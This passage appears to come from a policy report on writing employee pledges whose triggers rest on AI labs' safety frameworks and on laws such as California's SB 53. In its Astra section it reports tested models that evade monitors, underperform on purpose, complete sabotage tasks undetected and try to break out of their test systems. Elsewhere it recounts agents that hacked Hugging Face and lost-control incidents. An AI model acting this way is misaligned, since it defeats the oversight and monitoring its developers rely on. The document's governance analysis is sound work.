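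| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clause** | Halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Release a model past a Critical Capability Level only after a review accepts the remaining risk |
| **Who must act** | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The company, with the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of implementation | The company, with no officer named |
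| **Threshold** | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | Any Critical level, such as fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI |
| **Whose determination** | The group recommends and leadership decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the Risk Reports | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
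| **Which safeguards** | Not specified | Filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls, searches for jailbreaks, security controls | Whatever brings the risk to an "acceptable level", supported by a safety case |
| **By when** | During development, whatever the release plans | Continuously | Before release, and for models that automate research also before high-risk internal use |
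| **Exceptions** | A competitor with weaker safeguards | Measures may change if the new ones are as strong | Small, low-risk releases can skip the capability assessment |

### OpenAI's halt on Critical models

The sample trigger is concrete at OpenAI because the company has described the Critical threshold and must halt even if the model is still in training. If OpenAI found that a model was Critical and kept training it without having defined any Critical safeguards, signers could cite the sentence it had broken.

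But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, and OpenAI hasn't promised to publish them at that point. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 text left open how OpenAI would respond to Critical models. Employees outside the project might see only that training had stopped and then restarted.

After the halt, the safeguards must still "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do and may accept "any residual risks". A signer who thinks the safeguards are too weak therefore can't show that OpenAI broke a rule.

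OpenAI tests every covered model before release, but it tests a model during training only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. A model could therefore pass the threshold during training before OpenAI tests it. Drafters can partly fix this by citing the passage on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach a Critical level, because those models also require extra safeguards during development.

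The 2023 beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company continue work that made a Critical model safer. Version 2's instruction to halt development has no such exception, so a pledge that copied it word for word might require signers to walk out because colleagues were making the model safer. The pledge should exempt that work.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections has several strengths as the basis for a trigger. It doesn't depend on what competitors do, it sets a minimum for the filters, and it already applies. If Anthropic switched off the filters for ordinary users to save money, people outside the company would probably notice within days.

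The promise is in a column headed "our plan as a company", though, and a footnote describes that column as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, not as "separate or additional plans". In another part of the policy, Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with what its Risk Reports describe, *or* to track and report noteworthy changes. It could weaken a safeguard, disclose this in the next report, and argue that it had kept its word. Signers would answer that "we will maintain equally or more robust measures" is a promise wherever it appears. They can avoid most of this argument by quoting that sentence in the pledge and adding that a weakening counts even if Anthropic discloses it.

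There is much less to tie the sample trigger to at the higher thresholds. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic plans to keep and analyze logs of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, run ambitious security research projects, and publish Risk Reports with outside review. GovAI reads this as a commitment to pursue the goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says missing those goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but it doesn't make training conditional on meeting any of them.

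The recommendations to the industry are far more demanding. Under them, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access couldn't get significant help toward a catastrophe. That probably requires controls that bind the chief executive too. Anthropic could train such a model without these controls and break no promise, but the sample trigger might still fire because Anthropic has "stated" the recommendations. Replacing "stated" with "promised" would remove the ambiguity, but it would also remove most of what the trigger covers at this threshold.

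That leaves the commitments on competitors, two of which can require Anthropic to delay. They depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and the company warns that it will often lack enough information and have to use its best judgment. The duty to delay when Anthropic is ahead ends once it no longer *believes* it has a significant lead. If staff think the lead is six months and management thinks it is three weeks, neither can prove it. A pledge can use these commitments only if Anthropic has announced that one of them applies.

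### Google DeepMind's review before deployment

The sample trigger fails at Google DeepMind mainly because it refers to training. The company requires deployment safeguards, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring, before it releases a model that has passed a threshold, but it says further development doesn't require them.

Google does make security against theft a condition of further development. It can meet that condition by applying the security level it recommends for the threshold, or it can "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies do for similar models. Google could therefore meet the condition with poor security if every other leading lab's security were also poor. For models that can automate the work of its research teams, Google recommends RAND's Security Level 4 but stresses that the whole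 field must adopt it.

Version 3.1 does support a trigger based on use. When a model reaches a threshold for automating or accelerating AI research, Google may put it to high-risk internal use only after the governance function has accepted the remaining risk and the safety case. Google's examples of such use are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research. If managers let a model that had reached this threshold run experiments on its successor before this approval, they would break the rule even if they released nothing.

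The researchers on that project would know when the model began work, but they might not know whether anyone had approved it. Google aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and it "may also consider" informing other organizations, but it doesn't promise to tell staff. A usable trigger has to include a way for signers to find out whether it has been met.

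### Promises about risk and promises about procedure

A substantive commitment is a promise about the danger itself, such as keeping catastrophic risk contained. A procedural commitment is a promise that the company will take a particular step, such as publishing a report by a certain date. People who would resign over AI safety care about the danger, but it is much easier to establish whether a report came out than whether the risk is contained.

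OpenAI's release of its Astra model shows how hard the substantive question can be. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold and that its safeguards minimized the risk enough for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, Sol. Testers also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to break in during 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

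Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was also harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. It hadn't set a pass mark that would settle whether the safeguards were sufficient, so one employee could accept them while another could reasonably object that OpenAI was relying on monitors the model can evade.

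Procedural commitments avoid such disputes, but a company can keep every one of them and still do something dangerous. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to acknowledge in it when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. If Anthropic published a report on time, concluded in it that the danger was high, and explained why it was going ahead anyway, it would have complied. A trigger based only on the deadline would not fire in that case, but it would fire if a report that found no serious danger were a week late.

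Some procedures are also harder to check than they look. Anthropic must give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, but an employee without a copy can't tell how many others received one. This fixed minimum also becomes less useful as the company grows, because 200 people are 10 percent of a staff of 2,000 but only 2 percent of a staff of 10,000.

The most valuable procedural commitment in Anthropic's policy is probably to get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the argument about other companies' models plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Skipping that approval would remove a check just when the company was accepting a serious risk.

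Signers can get some evidence of when this applies from Anthropic's Risk Reports. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even partly on that argument, the report must compare Anthropic's models with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. Such a passage gives employees a good reason to ask whether the board and the Trust approved, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic needed approval, since "partly" is less than "a major role".

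### Pairing the two kinds

A drafter can use a procedural commitment to supply a date and some evidence, and a substantive condition to limit the trigger to cases worth acting on. The trigger "Anthropic publishes a required analysis late" is clear but may be trivial, while "Anthropic uses a dangerous model internally" is serious but vague. Anthropic's policy combines the two kinds of test by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed.

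A paired trigger could read, "Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analyzed in public, publishes no analysis within 30 days, and keeps using the model." A late report on a weak chatbot wouldn't meet this trigger. The trigger also wouldn't apply if Anthropic had stopped using the model while it finished the analysis.

Another pairing uses Anthropic's recommendations. Each Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the thresholds in its policy and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standards for the industry. Signers could therefore pledge to act if Anthropic keeps training more capable models after reporting that it has crossed a threshold and doesn't meet the matching standard, and they wouldn't need tests or definitions of their own.

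This would not be a breach trigger, because Anthropic never promised to meet the standard. Signers would be turning its advice into their own red line, and management could fairly answer that it had declined to make that commitment. The trigger would also give the company a reason to describe its safeguards more favorably in the next report. Some groups will accept these drawbacks at the automated research threshold, where the policy offers little else, but this kind of trigger is less useful for dangers that a firm promise already covers.

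### Leaving out harmless breaches

A breach trigger also needs a materiality condition, which limits it to breaches serious enough to justify the signers' response. Anthropic reported four lapses on October 15, 2024. Without this condition, one of them, the three-day delay, would have been enough to oblige employees to stop work. They would also have had to argue about whether replacing the placeholder test was a breach.

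The lapse in elicitation deserves more attention, because testers who don't take the best of several attempts can badly underestimate what a model can do. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20 percent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A tester who allows one attempt could declare the model safe even though a patient attacker would find it very useful. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and had disclosed the gap in an internal report, so this lapse was probably harmless too. But the same mistake with a model close to a threshold could have produced a wrong determination.

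Materiality should therefore depend on what a lapse allowed or could have hidden, rather than on how far the company departed from the text. A drafter could count a breach as material in any of these cases:

- It leaves a model past a threshold without a safeguard the company promised for it.
- It could have changed a determination.
- It keeps required information from the board or outside reviewers.
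- The company committed it deliberately, or hasn't corrected it 30 days after someone reported it.

Without the last item, a company could keep breaking small rules indefinitely. A deliberate breach belongs on the list even if it does no immediate harm, because it gives employees reason to doubt the company's other promises.

Someone has to decide whether the test has been met. Anthropic's policy already has a similar test for reports of noncompliance. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds "a material safety risk", it must promptly notify the board, and it *may* tell the public. A pledge could borrow that phrase to save drafting, but Anthropic would then decide what was material, and signers might never hear of the decision. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. A finding from that review would be better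 evidence, but the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing it, and the reviewers don't judge whether the outcome was safe. For most pledges, a small panel named in advance is more reliable, provided it can decide from published material.

A materiality condition can't help when a serious failure breaks no rule, so an independent red line suits that kind of failure better. On August 18, 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had not monitored every training run and evaluation in which models used tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered riskiest. OpenAI didn't describe this as noncompliance. Version 2 requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI deploys a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale, but it lists monitoring only as an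 example of such a safeguard. To claim a breach, signers would have had to argue that an evaluation counts as a large-scale deployment and that only monitoring would have been enough.

### When the company makes no determination

Most thresholds have no effect on a pledge until the company decides that a model has reached one, and the company may have no deadline for deciding. OpenAI's advisory group can ask for more research instead of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the framework sets no time limit on that research. Google carries out its main capability assessment before a model's first external release, so a model that stays inside the company may go longer without one. Google's threshold for accelerating AI research also requires that a model has already sped up progress substantially, so nobody can confirm that a model has reached it until after the speedup.

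A company may also announce something short of a determination. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring. On August 18 it wrote that it had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability". The formal finding came on September 1, 25 days after the first announcement. A trigger that required OpenAI to "determine that a model is Critical" would have left signers arguing until then about whether "may" was enough.

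OpenAI's framework partly addresses this period. When a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI must start work on safeguards even without a formal determination. Starting work is a weak requirement, but together with the passage on models forecast to become Critical, it supports a trigger that applies before the determination.

Drafters can deal with a missing determination by setting a default. If a company announces that it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, signers would treat the model as having crossed it unless the company publishes a finding within, say, 30 days. For Astra, that period would have ended on September 6, after OpenAI had made its finding. A default that took effect immediately would be a mistake, because OpenAI volunteered its uncertainty, and a company that faced a walkout for admitting doubt would keep quiet next time.

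A default doesn't work if the company never mentions the model, so signers can name an outside evaluator whose finding counts instead. The evaluator may conclude only that a crossing is plausible, so signers must specify how confident the finding has to be. The company can also refuse the evaluator access. Signers could count a refusal lasting more than 60 days as a crossing if the company is already using the model widely.

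The remaining option is to let signers who have lawful access to the evidence decide by a large majority. They would know more than any outsider, but they couldn't explain their decision to the other signers without risking a breach of confidentiality. This option is best used only to ask management to make a determination, not to trigger a stoppage.

### The sample trigger rewritten

Each version below names the text it relies on and uses 30 days as an example time limit. All of them would also need the materiality condition.

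For OpenAI, the trigger can keep its reference to training. Signers add a requirement to publish because the framework lets OpenAI specify its safeguards privately. They can't use this wording to challenge a published finding they think is wrong.

> OpenAI announces that a model has reached a Critical threshold in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, or that it cannot rule this out. OpenAI continues to develop the model for purposes other than making it safer. After 30 days, OpenAI has not published the safeguards that the framework requires during development and a finding that they are sufficient.

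For Anthropic, the general reference to training past a threshold has to come out of the trigger. Part (c) goes beyond anything the company has promised, so a group that wants the trigger to cover only broken commitments should leave that part out.

> (a) Anthropic weakens an ASL-3 protection listed in version 3.4 of its policy without an equally robust replacement, whether or not it discloses the change. (b) Competitors' conduct plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a model, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have not approved the Risk Report. (c) Anthropic reports that it has crossed the automated research threshold without meeting the standard it recommends to the industry, and it keeps training more capable models.

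For Google DeepMind, the trigger has to be tied to a model's use rather than its training. The trigger includes a written request because employees may have no other way to learn whether a review took place.

> Google releases a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, or puts a model that has reached a machine learning research level to high-risk internal use. In either case, Google has not first approved a safety case for that release or use, or does not confirm the approval within 30 days of a written request from staff.

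## Choosing the document and fixing its version

The triggers rewritten for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each name a numbered version of a framework. Companies keep replacing those versions, and OpenAI announced its next rewrite in August 2026. A pledge's drafters therefore have to decide what happens when the text changes. They also have to choose between documents, because some companies now keep one framework to satisfy the law and another that goes further.

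### Pinned, floating and stricter-of references

A pinned reference names one dated version of a framework, and later changes don't affect it. A floating reference means whatever version is in force when the company acts. A stricter-of reference uses both versions, so it covers any act that either one prohibits.

Let S₀ be the set of acts that the signed version bars, and Sₜ the set the current version bars. Failing to do something the framework requires, such as running a test, counts as an act. A pinned trigger covers S₀, a floating trigger covers Sₜ, and a stricter-of trigger covers every act in either set, S₀ ∪ Sₜ.

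Suppose a company's framework bars acts A, B and C in the table below when its employees sign a pledge. A year later, the company has lifted its ban on B because its rivals were catching up, and its ban on C because its researchers found that models able to copy themselves were less dangerous than they had feared. After an accident, it also banned D. S₀ is therefore {A, B, C} and Sₜ is {A, D}.

| Act | Pinned | Floating | Stricter-of | Worth acting on? |
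|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Releasing a model that can coach a novice through making a bioweapon, without filters | Covered | Covered | Covered | Yes |
| B. Training that model further before its weights are secure | Covered | | Covered | Yes |
| C. Training a model that can copy itself, without extra security | Covered | | Covered | No |
| D. Testing hacking agents without monitoring them | | Covered | Covered | Yes |

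The floating trigger misses B because the company removed the trigger when it removed the rule. A floating pledge at Anthropic would have lost its trigger this way on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety framework replaced the commitment to pause.

The pinned trigger keeps B but misses D, and it requires signers to act over C, a rule the lab now considers mistaken. Anthropic's autonomous replication threshold, which became a checkpoint in 2024, is a real example of C. A pledge pinned to version 1.0 would still oblige people to walk out if a model could copy itself and lacked ASL-3 safeguards.

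The stricter-of trigger covers everything worth acting on, but it also covers C. Signers would want {A, B, D}, and no formula that uses only the two texts can produce that set, because B and C are both in the old version and missing from the new one. To tell them apart, someone has to look at why the company dropped each rule.

A lab may also stop assessing its models against the version a pledge is pinned to. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework redefined the threshold for automated AI research, so signers of a pledge pinned to version 2.2 could no longer count on Anthropic to determine whether the old threshold had been met, and would have needed an outside evaluator.

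A pledge that refers to the stricter of the signed and current versions can miss a rule that was added and then dropped or weakened between them. For example, staff access to Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports began with version 3.0 and narrowed in version 3.4. Someone who had signed under version 2.2 would not find the wider access in either the signed version or the current one. Drafters could include every version since signing, but the pledge would then accumulate every rule the company had adopted and abandoned in that time.

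The floating half of the reference creates a risk for signers too, because it can oblige them to stop work over a rule that the company added after they signed and that they have never read. A materiality condition reduces this risk by excluding minor breaches, such as missing a new filing deadline.

### Precedents in law and lending

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they require people to follow a technical standard that a private body publishes and revises. They can adopt one edition, which is called static incorporation by reference, or adopt the standard as the publisher amends it, which is called dynamic incorporation. American federal regulations generally have to name an edition, which is why some still point to standards that are decades old. Dynamic incorporation avoids that problem, but it lets a private body change the law without a vote.

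Lenders have a compromise that suits a pledge better. Loan agreements often limit how much a company may borrow relative to its earnings, and both figures depend on accounting rules, so a change in those rules can put a borrower over the limit even if it hasn't borrowed more. Many agreements therefore freeze the accounting rules at signing, or let the two sides negotiate a new limit after a change and keep using the old rules until they agree.

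Signers can copy that arrangement by keeping their pledge tied to the old text until they have approved the new one. They need it more than lenders do, because an AI company writes its own framework, whereas borrowers don't write the accounting rules.

### Re-signing, expiry and archived copies

Re-signing lets signers read the changes after each revision, keep the rules they still want, and drop any that turned out to be mistaken. But Anthropic revised its policy so often that its employees would have had to re-sign four times between February and July 2026.

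Suppose 300 people had signed under version 3.0 and 10 percent of the remaining signers forgot to renew each time. After four renewals, about 197 (300 × 0.9⁴) would remain. If the pledge needed 200 people to take effect, it would have lapsed without anyone changing their mind. A company could bring this about by publishing frequent small revisions.

Silence should therefore leave the old text in force. A two-thirds vote could be enough to remove a rule, because that only releases people from an obligation. Any new obligation, beyond the rules that the floating half brings in, should require each person's own signature. All signers, including those who join later, should share one signed version. Otherwise they would have different triggers, and nobody could say how many were bound.

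An expiry date keeps people from staying bound by a text that everyone has forgotten to update. Twelve months is a reasonable term, since the laws described below require companies to review their frameworks every year. A shorter term would make it easier for management to postpone a controversial decision until the pledge expires. Renewal should open at least a month before the expiry date so there is no gap.

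Signers should also keep their own copy of the document. Anthropic leaves old versions on its website, but a pledge shouldn't depend on a company to keep doing so. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file, makes the copy easy to check. Changing even one comma produces a different hash. If the pledge includes the hash, anyone can run the same program on a copy years later and see whether it is the same file. The hash doesn't preserve the document or prove where it came from, so someone outside the company should download the file on the day of signing and store it.

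Finally, the pledge needs a list of the other documents that count as part of the text. Much of what a framework requires depends on definitions elsewhere, such as RAND's security levels. Companies also put important rules outside the framework. OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule for monitoring alarms in a blog post, and Anthropic removed a goal from its Roadmap after meeting it. Signers who want such a rule to count have to list the document and archive it too. Unlisted documents don't count, so the company can't change the signed text by reinterpreting it elsewhere.

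### What the laws require

California's SB 53 already governs the largest developers' frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice does the same for companies that sign it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but New York's RAISE Act isn't in force yet. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

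California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the model. Its framework duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models internally. The law doesn't specify where a threshold should be or how strong a safeguard must be.

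The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this but requires a description "in detail" of how the company *handles* each subject. Lawmakers later softened the act with an amendment that cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits whistleblower protections and third-party audits. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

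The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, a higher standard on paper than either state sets. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a framework might contain. It has risk tiers, the safeguards for each, a method for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and an estimate of when the company will reach the next tier.

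| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | For companies that sign |
| **Publishing** | Whole framework, with limited redactions | Whole framework, with limited redactions | Summary, where necessary |
| **Review** | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |
| **Material changes** | New text and a justification public within 30 days | New text and a justification public within 30 days | New text to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog |
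| **Incident reports** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Deadline depends on severity |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protection for staff who manage serious risks | None in the act | EU whistleblower directive |

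Both state laws use a floating reference. They penalize a company for failing to comply with its own framework, but they let it change the framework first. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, described the minimum SB 53 requires as adopting a plan of your choice and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

The 30-day rule also allows a gap between changing a framework and publishing the change. A company could weaken its framework on March 1, do something on March 10 that the old text barred, and publish the new text on March 30. Lawyers might dispute whether the unpublished version was in force on March 10, but employees would have had no way to know about it. A pledge can avoid this dispute by defining the current version as the latest one the company had published by the day of the act.

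Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53, and New York's act creates no private right to sue either. The fines are small relative to the labs' revenue. In California, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose at most 0.2 percent of it for a violation, and the leading labs are far larger. The ban on false statements may matter more. Both laws bar a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework or about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

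The whistleblower rules are the part of California's SB 53 most useful to signers. If an employee who manages serious risks shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on a product team probably doesn't, but SB 53 leaves in place an older section of the Labor Code that protects any employee who reports violations of the law.

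These protections depend on which version of the framework bars an act. An employee can report a violation of SB 53, which includes a breach of the current legal framework, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An act that is in S₀ but no longer in Sₜ doesn't breach the current framework, so only the second ground is left. A signer would therefore need evidence of danger to report act B from the earlier example, but could point to the breach itself when reporting act A.

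### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026. It is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. Signers can tie their pledge to a specific version of the summary, but not of the full European document unless OpenAI publishes it. Anthropic likewise keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

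The Preparedness Framework remains in use beside it. The two texts overlap but differ on several points that matter to a pledge.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe harm** | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
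| **Top cyber level** | Critical | Tier 3, in nearly the same words |
| **Development** | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No instruction to halt |
| **Release** | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Residual risk must be acceptable, or further safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" it |
| **Manipulation** | Left to other policies | Included, but OpenAI hasn't defined any tiers |
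| **Loss of control** | Safeguards against misalignment, research on self-copying | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
| **Competitors** | Safeguards may drop if a rival is careless | No such clause |
| **Changes** | Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides | Legal team oversees, board bodies see material updates, changelog within 30 days |

The legal framework is stronger than the voluntary Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers smaller disasters. If a model carried out a cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage, that would count as severe harm under the legal framework but not under the Preparedness Framework. The legal framework also covers manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and it has no competitor clause.

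The legal framework's duties are much weaker than the Preparedness Framework's. Its processes apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. A model *may* be approved for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which suggests that OpenAI would stop if it weren't, but nothing in the text requires OpenAI to stop. If OpenAI kept training a Critical model without specifying safeguards, it would violate the Preparedness Framework but perhaps no definite duty in the legal framework.

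The law allows a company to make firmer promises than this. In METR's example, the developer promises lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, while OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run such tests. An older draft of METR's example, included in the same document, also required RAND's Security Level 3 *before* a company developed a model that could succeed half the time at hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. A company that made those promises in its legal framework could be fined for breaking them, which gives its lawyers a reason to put firm promises in the voluntary document or leave them out of both.

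The legal framework also shows why a pledge needs a list of linked documents. It refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, but doesn't name a version. When the promised rewrite appears, the meaning of that part of the legal framework will change even if OpenAI doesn't edit the text. The legal framework also summarizes an incident response plan but doesn't reproduce it. A pledge tied only to the legal framework would leave out the deployment rules in the appendix and the procedures in the plan.

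### Alleged violations so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, before OpenAI had published its legal framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI said this was the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

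The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for any such model, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company denied this. OpenAI said its wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card. Its tests suggested the model lacked that ability, though OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

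OpenAI's clarification may well reflect what it originally meant, but OpenAI made it in a document about the same model the rule applied to. A pledge should therefore say that later explanations don't change the signed text. A panel can still consider them when the wording is really unclear.

The same accusation would be harder to make today. SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with its official framework, and since May that has been the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no specific rule about misalignment safeguards at the equivalent cyber tier. The critics could still argue that OpenAI had misled the public by claiming to follow the Preparedness Framework.

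According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state found that the attack on Hugging Face also fell below SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. The law's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI then asked California to require monitoring while companies train and evaluate models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an industry executive who thought such a requirement might prevent disasters but also hold back smaller rivals.

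On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and accuses OpenAI of stonewalling investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI has said it is strengthening its isolation and monitoring of tests.

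California's claims against OpenAI rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, with penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Both are general laws that don't depend on how a company words its framework. No penalty for breaking a framework appears to have been announced under SB 53 by early December 2026, so nobody knows how a court would read a phrase such as "acceptable levels".

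### Which document to cite

The choice of document depends on what the signers plan to do. People who intend to stop work need a rule about the danger itself. At OpenAI, the best such rule is the Preparedness Framework's halt on Critical models. Staff who manage serious risks and mainly intend to report problems may do better with the legal framework, because they have stronger protection when they report a breach of it.

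A large group can name both documents and list the passages it relies on in each. It could also count a court's finding that the company violated its legal framework. Relying on the courts alone would be too slow, since the attorney general sued almost four months after OpenAI revealed the attack, and a court must still rule on the complaint before there is a finding.

A version clause for the OpenAI trigger could read as follows.

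> The framework is version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the archived copy whose hash appears below, together with the documents on the attached list. An act counts as a breach if this text bars it, or if it breaks the latest version OpenAI had published by the day of the act or any document that has replaced the framework. Later explanations by OpenAI do not change the archived text. A rule stays in force unless two-thirds of the signers vote to remove it. The pledge ends after twelve months unless the signers renew it.

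## Making a weakened framework a trigger in itself

A pledge tied to whichever version of the framework is stricter keeps a rule in force for its signers after the company deletes it. But they can act only when the company does something the rule barred, and by then it may have trained the model and announced a release date. A weakening trigger lets signers act when the company weakens the framework, while the change is still easy to reverse.

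The pledge's trigger has to be more specific than "the company weakens its framework," because with nearly every revision, signers would disagree about whether it counted as weakening. A framework can become weaker in at least seven ways.

| Kind of weakening | Example |
|---|---|
| A threshold rises | Anthropic dropped the lower of its two AI research thresholds in version 3.0 |
| Safeguards loosen | Anthropic's ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
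| The scope narrows | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion |
| An exception appears | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival is careless |
| A commitment becomes a goal or a recommendation | Anthropic now only recommends RAND's Security Level 4 |
| A check disappears | Anthropic no longer promises separate internal reviewers for draft Risk Reports |
| Practice lapses while the text stays the same | Anthropic's testers left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests in 2024 |

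Some of these changes are easy to overlook. GovAI noticed that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also removed radiological and nuclear risks, without explaining why in the document. OpenAI did give reasons when it dropped persuasion from its framework.

A trigger based on edits to the framework doesn't cover a company that stops following a rule without changing the text. The breach trigger covers that lapse if the rule is firm, but if the rule is loosely worded, the company can do a little less each year without breaking or editing it. Signers at Anthropic can partly address this by archiving a Risk Report along with the policy, because each new report must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous one.

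### The textual test

The simplest test compares the wording of the two versions.

> The company deletes a commitment listed in the annex, or rewords it so that the company can choose not to follow it.

The annex quotes perhaps five sentences from the signed framework. After each revision, someone checks the new text for them. The trigger fires if one is missing, or if "we will" has become "we may", "we aim to" or "we recommend".

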